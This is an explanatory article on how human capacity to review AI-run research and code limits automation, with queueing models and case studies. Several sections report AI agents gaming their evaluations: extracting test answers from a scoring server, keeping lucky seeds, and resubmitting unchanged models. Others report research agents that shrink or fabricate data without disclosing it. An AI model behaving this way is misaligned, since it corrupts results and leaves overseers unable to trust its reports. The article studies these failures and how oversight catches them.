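# Human review capacity as a limit on AI-run research

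## What AI-run experiments produce and what it means to check them

Human review capacity is the number of research results that the available people can check, to a stated depth, in a given time. It has become a subject of study because of AI agents, which use a language model to search the literature, write code, launch experiments, analyse the output and write a report with little human help. In machine learning, where an experiment needs only a computer, agents can produce results faster than people can check them. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reached their highest level in mid-August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. It is an open question whether a shortage of human checkers limits how much research people can safely hand over to AI. The question is most pressing in alignment research, which tries to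 make AI systems act as their developers intend.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. It stands in for the future difficulty of humans supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, with the weak model in the human's place. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small open-weight model, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, about eight times its size. On the main dataset, the student trained on the teacher's imperfect judgments and then had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

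The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), has two reference points. The lower one is the teacher's own accuracy. The upper one is the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. A method's score is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

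In a made-up example, the teacher gets 60% right and a student with the correct answers gets 80%. A student who reaches 75% with only the teacher's help would score 0.75, and one who does no better than the teacher would score 0.

Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Then nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, took over. Each worked in an isolated computing environment, but they shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a server that scored the predictions they submitted. The authors gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction (one should try interpretability tools, another should reweight the data) and prescribed no workflow. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

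The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The humans were adapting old methods, and the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the server that held the test answers. Wen and colleagues concede that this made their test set more like a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method before the real test. The best of many attempts on such data will score higher than it would on new data.

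### What checking the agents' work turned up

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with the research problem. On a mathematics dataset, one noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a coding dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out how to group programs by the model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct ones. Some agents tried many random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next. Others extracted the test answers from the server by changing the prediction on a single example and checking whether the score rose.

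The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Capping submissions suppressed the exploits only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the team detected and disqualified these entries and that the exploits do not invalidate the main result.

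The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods from the chat data on mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where its score was still about double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker on code.

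A final trial applied one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their implementation was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. A single trial of one method is also not conclusive. But they observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models the agents worked with.

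### Five depths of checking

For review, a result is one claim from an experiment, together with the code, data and logs behind it. The weak-to-strong study illustrates why each claim needs separate review. The claim that its method scores 0.78 on the chat data can be true even if the claim that the method improves the training of Claude Sonnet 4 is false, and the two claims need different checks. Five levels of checking are common, and they differ in how much of the original work the checker takes on trust.

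The shallowest kind of check is automatic and tests whether a result meets conditions that someone wrote down in advance, such as a score on held-out data. A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), added several more automatic checks. Its agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, produced 1,601 training methods aimed at ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not revise it after seeing the score. One monitor, also a Claude model, checked the code against a list of rules, including a ban on benchmark data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. After the runs, a third round of monitoring reviewed the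 agents' full records and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that noise would raise its score.

That 2.4% includes only what the monitors caught, so it can't be used to estimate how much they missed. Automatic checks are weakest against shortcuts that nobody foresaw. The weak-to-strong study had a second check, which used test questions from a different source than the training questions, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed that too.

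The next check is to read the write-up and ask whether the claim is plausible and follows from the evidence on the page. This check is weak because an agent may leave out what it did. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, demonstrated this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a puzzle that could not have appeared in any training data, then randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A legitimate method should therefore score no higher than about 80% or 70%. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% where the ceiling was 70%, and the code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system had made up a synthetic dataset to save time. Neither paper disclosed what the system had done. The AI Scientist v2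 reported 100% accuracy in three of its twenty runs. In such cases it had often cut down the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader who did not know about the flipped labels would have had little reason to doubt the figures.

Reading the code and logs shows whether the experiment that ran matches the one in the write-up, and what else the agent tried. (Both this and reading the write-up count as reading review, in which a person judges a result without running anything.) To measure how much the code and logs help, Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half of them flawed, and asked it to identify the flawed ones. With the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, catching 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagging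 30% of the sound ones. The auditor was a model, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, so the figures do not carry over directly to human readers, but the reason for the improvement probably does. A paper that reports only the best of many attempts looks the same as a paper that reports the only attempt, whereas the logs show the other attempts.

Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation record had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials. It had never chosen that candidate before the swap.

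If the agent trained only one model with one seed, a reader can't tell from the code and logs whether the score was due to luck. The code may be correct and the log complete, and the score may still be unusually high for that method.

Rerunning a result means executing the original code again to see whether the same result comes out. With the same data, seed and conditions, the numbers should often agree almost to the last digit, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). With different seeds, the spread of scores shows how much of the first score was due to chance. But a rerun depends on what the agent or its developers saved. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 24 runnable research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce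 a particular run.

A rerun also repeats every mistake in the code. If a program wrongly includes its test examples in the training data, it will report the same inflated accuracy on every run, and someone who reruns it without reading the code will be reassured. Reading the code might have revealed the error. Deeper checks therefore do not make the shallower ones redundant.

Replication is the most extensive check, because it tests the claim again with new code, new data or both to see whether it holds beyond the original experiment. The tests on mathematics and code in the weak-to-strong study were replications, and they exposed a limit in the second method that no rerun on the chat data could have revealed. The National Academies point out that a failed replication may reflect an error in the original or a real, previously unknown source of variation, and that telling the two apart takes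 further work. The result of the production trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is similarly ambiguous, because the method may not transfer or the team may not have implemented it well.

A successful replication can miss a flaw that it shares with the original study. Alignment research is prone to this because researchers often measure a proxy for what they care about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. A second team could confirm with new code and new questions of the same kind that a method lowers the deception score, but this would add no support for inferring from that score that the model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) centre their argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* on errors of this kind. They expect agents to produce alignment research that looks compelling but contains systematic errors, even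 when the agents don't intend to sabotage it, and they expect these errors to be harder to find than those in human work.

The literature uses the terms for these checks inconsistently. The National Academies call a rerun "reproducibility" and reserve "replicability" for studies that collect new data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls work reproducible with the same data and analysis, replicable with different data, robust with a different analysis of the same data, and generalisable when both change. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024), reproducibility covers both the reuse of the original code and its reimplementation by outsiders. As defined above, a "rerun" uses the original code on the original data, while a "replication" changes at least one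 of them.

### Three meanings of "the human bottleneck"

People who write about automated research often describe humans as the bottleneck, and they can mean at least three different shortages.

One limit on research is a shortage of people to propose ideas and try them out. Wen and colleagues start from the premise that alignment has more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents directly relieve this shortage. Chen and colleagues found that agents given an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, over 30 runs of each kind, though the problems all had ready-made benchmarks to optimise.

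Another is a shortage of people to check the results. Chen and colleagues required the short papers partly because their agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Software teams report something similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, a news article on that paper, some people already feel that human review is becoming a bottleneck, and Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer over all proposed code changes. Human review did not become a bottleneck in the weak-to-strong study, where the researchers report spending far less time verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them.

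The remaining shortage is of people who can decide which problems deserve attention and which findings to build on. Researchers often call this skill "research taste". In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its human staff still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and that they have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

Review capacity concerns the second shortage. It is easy to confuse with the third because the same senior people often do both jobs in a small team, but the two shortages need different remedies. A research lead with excellent taste can still build on a score that came from a leaked test set, and a careful checker can confirm a result that was not worth having. Relieving the first shortage makes the second worse unless checking also speeds up, since every additional agent produces more claims that somebody may need to examine.

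## Review capacity, backlog and coverage

Whether people can keep up with research agents depends on their review capacity relative to the production rate, the number of results agents finish in a given time. Coverage is the share of results that people check to a stated depth, and the backlog is the set of results still waiting for that check.

Suppose that agents finish 200 results a week. Five reviewers each have 20 hours a week for checking, and one check takes two hours. Together they can check 50 results a week, so coverage is 25%. The other 150 results join the backlog, which reaches 1,500 after ten weeks. If the agents then stopped work, the reviewers would still need 30 weeks to catch up.

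*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes can cause heavy losses, gives the general rule. It counts the backlog in hours of review, and the backlog can never fall below zero:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + hours of new review work − hours available

In the example, each week's 200 results need 400 hours of review and the reviewers have 100, so the backlog grows by 300 hours a week. The paper also applies Little's law, a standard result about queues, by which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of items leaving the queue per period. With 1,500 results waiting and 50 leaving each week, a newly finished result would wait 30 weeks. The agents in the weak-to-strong study needed five days to reach their best score, so other agents could build on an unchecked result many times before a reviewer opened it.

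### Queues below full capacity

A queue can form even when a team has capacity to spare, because results arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI output and use a standard formula for the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average time per check

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and v measures how much checking times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The formula treats the team as a single pool. In the example, the pool clears 50 results a week, or one every tenth of a working day. If v is 1, the average wait is a tenth of a day when 25 results arrive each week, nine tenths of a day at 45, and almost five days at 49. At 50, the wait grows without limit. A team that plans to use nearly all of its review capacity should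 therefore expect long delays.

Errors that reviewers miss reduce capacity further, because some come back as extra work for the same people. Suppose one in ten checked results later turns out to be flawed and takes five more hours to sort out. The average time per result rises from 2 hours to 2.5, and capacity falls from 50 results a week to 40. In a simulation by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task took one hour by hand and an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including rework. But occasional long repairs held up the tasks behind them, so people still waited longer with AI unless tasks arrived at more than about three quarters of the rate the team could handle by hand.

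### What gives way when production exceeds capacity

A team that wants to keep its backlog from growing has to satisfy a simple condition:

production rate × coverage × hours per check ≤ reviewer hours

With 100 reviewer hours, the team in the example has four options.

| Response | Results produced a week | Hours per check | Coverage | Backlog after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the backlog grow | 200 | 2 | 25% | 1,500 |
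| Leave the rest unchecked for good | 200 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| Make checks shallower | 200 | 0.5 | 100%, at the lesser depth | 0 |
| Hold production back | 50 | 2 | 100% | 0 |

The team could also hire reviewers. It would need 20 to check all 200 results at full depth, and 40 if the agents then doubled their output.

Leaving results unchecked does little harm if nobody uses them, and low coverage does not by itself mean that many results are wrong. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on AI and the demand for labour, is careful to separate the two. It also allows for machines to do a fixed share *m* of the checking at any volume:

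coverage = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

If machines do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, coverage is 60%. In the example, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, so coverage is 40%. As production rises, the share checked by people shrinks towards zero and coverage falls towards 20%. The formula treats a machine's check as equal to a person's, so it overstates coverage when agents find shortcuts that nobody wrote a rule against.

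Shallower checks are harder to notice than a growing backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo derive how a reviewer should behave to minimise the combined loss from missed errors and delay. The reviewer glances at each draft and estimates the probability that it contains an error. A closer look is worthwhile only if that probability, multiplied by the loss from a missed error and by the rate at which checking removes the risk, exceeds the loss from making everything else in the queue wait. A busier queue increases the loss from delay, so the reviewer passes more drafts after only a glance and spends less time on the rest.

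The same happens when drafts get riskier, because the extra checking lengthens the queue. In one simulation, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the number of drafts constant but made risky ones more common. The probability of error at which the reviewer began to check rose from about 11% to 33%. They chose the settings for illustration and did not observe real reviewers. Their model also relies on the reviewer's first glance being informative. That may be optimistic for research written up by agents, since Luo and colleagues' auditing model did no better than chance when given only the paper.

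Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that the decline is more abrupt. They consider software teams in which a person must approve every change an agent makes. In their account, once reviewers have less time per change than the minimum needed to understand it, review no longer affects the decision at all, and people approve changes because the automatic tests passed. The argument is conceptual, with no data, and assumes that the organisation puts speed before depth and that nobody takes responsibility for changes in batches. A sudden drop is still plausible for any one kind of flaw. If an error is visible only in the logs, a reviewer who no longer has time to open them will miss it every time. Across many kinds of flaw, the decline would look more gradual.

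Romanchuk and Bondar also point out that the approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change. A team that spends half an hour on each of 200 results could report full coverage, even if a sound check takes two hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week for human review, and notes that this figure does not measure the depth of the review or the errors that reviewers missed.

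Holding production back is the only option in the table that keeps both coverage and depth. The blog post *the final bottleneck* describes how the open-source project Pi does this by automatically closing proposed code changes, except those from people the project trusts, and by sometimes pausing all contributions. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends a similar control on what enters the review queue. Limiting reviewers' hours protects them but doesn't stop the backlog from growing, so the paper proposes raising the cost of submitting work when the queue is full, much as a city might charge drivers at rush hour. Research agents need not run fewer experiments under such a control. An agent could run 200 and submit 50, provided that neither people nor other agents rely on the remaining 150. That condition would have been hard to meet in the weak-to-strong study, because the agents shared their findings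 on a forum as they worked.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain from speeding up only part of a process. Let a project take one unit of time, and let checking take up a share *s* of it. The remaining work takes 1 − *s*. If agents do that work *k* times as fast, it takes (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*, while the checking still takes *s*. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

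speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

In a ten-week project with two weeks of checking, *s* is 20%. If agents do the other eight weeks of work ten times as fast, that work takes 0.8 weeks. The whole project then takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast, and checking rises from 20% to 71% of the time. Even if agents did the rest instantly, the two weeks of checking would remain, so the project as a whole can't be sped up more than fivefold.

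This limit holds only if people check every result and each check takes as long as before. If the team checks a quarter of the results, checking takes half a week, the overall speed-up rises to 7.7, and the ceiling rises to 20. An organisation under pressure to move fast can therefore gain a lot by checking less.

The law also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. If the agents use their speed to run ten times as many experiments, and people check all of them, the project takes 28 weeks instead of ten, and checking takes up 20 of those weeks. The time per result still falls by the same factor of 3.6, but people spend ten times as long checking.

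Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain the bottleneck in its own code review. It also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If code were a fair measure of work, an eightfold gain would be possible only if the tasks that had not sped up, including review, once took at most an eighth of an engineer's time. Otherwise, engineers must now spend less time on each line. Anthropic's figures do not show which is true, and the company warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain.

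Experts disagree about whether bottlenecks of this kind will last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants expected AI research to advance at a manageable pace because people would still have to do the parts that AI could not. Others expected faster progress to remove each bottleneck soon after it appeared. A third possibility was that research would keep creating new kinds of work for people. Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to decide between these views in advance using evidence, since each side could explain away the other's observations.

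Unlike most things that limit research, such as access to computers, checking can be skipped, because a team can use a result that nobody has checked. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards doing this, leaving less time for human review as research speeds up. Amdahl's law cannot predict whether managers will insist on checking, only how much it slows a project down if they do.

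### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a broader account that allows for this choice. They define oversight as people understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing what AI systems produce. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise and monitoring tools as well as people's time. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets.

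The gap is the difference between the checking that results need and the checking they get. It does not depend directly on capacity, because an organisation may not use all the capacity it has. In the worked example, fully checking every result would take 400 hours a week, and the five reviewers have capacity for 100. If a manager moves two of them to other work, the results get 60 hours of checking and the gap is 340 hours, although capacity is still 100. Chan and colleagues track changes in demand instead of measuring the gap in hours. They avoid setting an absolute level of demand because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for more oversight.

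Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Agents that write code and run experiments free researchers to spend more time on oversight, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers might use the time to advance AI capabilities instead. Agents also leave detailed logs, and an organisation can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. AI tools may make review cheaper or more effective. If agents come to make fewer mistakes than people, their work will need less oversight.

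But automation can also widen the gap between the work that needs review and people's capacity to review it. Agents produce more experiments and code to review, and their errors may be more frequent or harder to spot. Their results may also be difficult to understand, for instance if they rely on new mathematics. Faster progress could raise the stakes of each decision while leaving less time to make it. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they once gained by writing it. This loss of knowledge could be slow to appear, because researchers who stop writing experiments today still remember how they work, while someone hired in five years may never have learned.

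Chan and colleagues do not estimate which effects are larger. Some also counteract each other over time. Better logs help only if somebody reads them, and a company that saves researchers' time through automation can use that time for more review or employ fewer reviewers.

### Measuring the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track which way the gap is moving, and several concern review. One would use software to record how researchers divide their time among activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. If output doubled while the hours of review stayed the same, each result would get half as much review time on average. The method raises privacy concerns, and hours are an imperfect guide to quality because a tired reviewer may catch less than a fresh one in the same time.

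A more direct metric counts the errors that escaped review. A company would randomly sample its agents' output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and record what kind of human review each item had. It would then track the severity of any defects and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. Comparing items that had different levels of review would show how much review helped, unless reviewers had given the riskiest items the most attention. If defects become more common while the level of review stays constant, the work needs more oversight than before.

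This is the most laborious of the oversight metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. People can often agree on what counts as a defect in code, but they may disagree about a scientific analysis, and a defect in an analysis may not be found until long after publication. The metric also omits errors that nobody finds. An organisation can address this by planting errors. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how many attempts the usual oversight catches. Because the number of planted errors is known, this gives a true detection rate, but only for the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought of.

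In a limited retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users, if it had read every code change. All of these bugs had escaped whatever checks were in place at the time. But the test covers only bugs that caused an incident, so it cannot measure how many other errors got through or what share of all errors human reviewers caught.

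Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review AI work or intervene in it. This data would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company might review less because its agents had become more reliable or because its reviewers could not keep up, and only a measure of the errors that got past review would distinguish the two.

### Mo's extrapolation

Without such data, estimates of how fast the gap will grow depend on proxies. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, defines the "verification gap" as the distance between scientific output and people's ability to check it, and calculates that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 in five years. The calculation uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and its main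 figure is the length at which agents succeed half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, it would double 15 times at the faster rate and between eight and nine times at the slower one. Mo uses 2⁸ and 2¹⁵ as the limits and assumes that human capacity stays constant.

In the worked example, even the lower figure would mean 50,000 results a week but only 50 checks, or 0.1% coverage. But the calculation treats longer tasks as if they were more results. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Fifteen more doublings would bring this to about 390,000 hours, or almost 200 years of full-time work. An agent capable of such a task would take on far larger projects, each of which might produce many claims or only a few. The number of projects would depend on how many agents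 people chose to run and how much money and computing power they had.

Anthropic's published figures suggest that task length is a poor guide to the volume of output. In about two years from March 2024, the length of task its models could complete rose from four minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 180. Code merged per engineer rose only eightfold over a similar period. On GitHub, the volume of code changes grew faster than task length. Users made about one billion changes in 2025 and were making 275 million a week by mid-2026, 14 times the 2025 rate, whereas a task length that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Neither count measures research results, and review may itself have limited how much code Anthropic merged.

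The assumption of constant human capacity is also pessimistic. Mo doubts that AI can take over the checking, because people would then have to check the AI checkers, but also proposes tiers of review that would let the same reviewers cover more work. If these and other measures doubled review capacity every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and Mo's range would shrink to between 8 and about 1,000. The extrapolation is therefore weak evidence for any particular number. The prediction that coverage will fall is easier to defend, since coverage falls whenever production outgrows capacity. A team can also get into difficulty without a 250-fold increase, as in the worked example, where agents produce only four times as much as the reviewers can check.

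## Where human checking has fallen behind, and where it has not

Growth far smaller than Mo's extrapolation has already strained human checking in software, mathematics and academic publishing. Software has the best measurements, because every proposed change to a program leaves a record of who reviewed it and whether it was accepted.

### Code review inside companies

Anthropic reports that its own human code review "has become a new bottleneck", but it gives no figures for how long a change waits for a reviewer or what share of changes a person reads. Most of its figures concern output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though the company suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error,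 which the engineer overseeing it thought would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic also reports signs that Claude needs less supervision. Its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over less often than a year ago. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the coding tasks that were most open-ended, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. But a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session counted as a success only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. A hurried user who overlooked a mistake could therefore raise the success rate.

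A similar bottleneck has appeared in computer security. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic, patching vulnerabilities is now slower than finding them.

Better measurements exist for a company that does not develop frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product.) The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, had its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to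 April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

Output did double among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and removed company-wide trends using developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, but the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

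The company's total volume of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The records show how the company coped:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
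| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Total volume rose to 3.1 times the baseline. For every 100 pull requests in the baseline period, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Comments grew more slowly. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

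Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging, after adjusting for size. The company handled the extra load by sending more work to AI reviewers, and towards the end of the period it also began to approve some changes automatically. The queue for reviews with comments never returned to its earlier speed.

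### What a flat revert rate can establish

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six percentage points. The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge more.

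If the reduced review had let through many changes that broke the product at once, the company would probably have had to undo more of them. The flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence against that kind of failure. It is much weaker evidence that review still worked as well as before, because the number of flaws that get through depends on how many there were to begin with:

share of changes with a missed flaw = flaw rate × (1 − detection rate)

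Suppose that 10% of changes are flawed and reviewers catch 60% of the flaws. Then 4% of all changes go in with a flaw. If better coding tools cut the flaw rate to 6% but overloaded reviewers catch only a third of the flaws, the figure is still 4%. A team that tracked only this figure could not tell that its reviewers' detection rate had almost halved.

Counting reverts also misses many of the flaws that get through, because somebody has to notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. A slow memory leak may go unnoticed for months, and code that nobody understands may do no harm until somebody needs to alter it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The number of reverts also grows with the volume of changes, even if the share reverted stays constant. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels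 of AI use, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

The data also fit a more favourable reading, in which much of the old human review was unnecessary and the AI reviewers caught most of what mattered. To tell this apart from a fall in the detection rate, the company would have to plant known flaws or have people carefully review a random sample of the changes that skipped human review.

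### Open-source projects

Code written for AI research shows a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if at least one person other than the author left a formal review. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had traces of AI authorship. Those without such traces were reviewed about 80% of the time, roughly the same rate as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower.

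That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for most of it. The review rate fell below 30% among "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors who show the strongest signs of automation. People had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, so agents cannot explain the whole difference. Developers can also use AI without leaving a trace, and their work would count as human, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

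In open source more widely, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of them came from people who did not own any of the code they were changing. Maintainers were more careful with outsiders than with core members when the work was entirely human, but when AI was involved, outsiders' changes went through faster and with less scrutiny. The study did not establish what kinds of work people gave to AI, so the tasks may have been easier.

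Someone may have looked at AI-written code even when there was no formal review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research in which people often steered an agent as it worked instead of reviewing its code independently afterwards. Someone who steers an agent may know the code well, but they lack a second reader's distance and may share the agent's mistaken assumptions. The same survey cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. These findings suggest that AI-written changes often get either no independent review or a longer one than usual.

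Some maintainers have responded by limiting what enters the review queue, as the Pi project does with pull requests from strangers. This protects the maintainers' time but turns away some good work from newcomers. A company cannot easily restrict submissions from its own engineers in this way, which may be one reason the firm that He and colleagues studied changed how it reviewed code rather than how much it accepted.

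### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

The increase in mathematics has been more sudden. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Only some of the proofs in these manuscripts came in a form that a computer could check.

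According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published only the results it judged significant enough. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings. The company acknowledged that it had verified some results more thoroughly than others and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors.

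OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, as a result, a construction on which the other two relied. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

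Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but the true flaw rate could be higher or lower, because nobody has published how many of the 722 an expert has read closely, and some of the 14 revisions may have been minor. If experts had checked 100 manuscripts and found all 17 problems among them, the rate in that group would be 17%. Some claims in the release would also take specialists a long time to judge. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which computing problems are hard even to solve approximately, and mathematicians often need months or years to accept a result of that importance. The checks made in the first days after the release are therefore weak evidence of how many manuscripts will prove correct.

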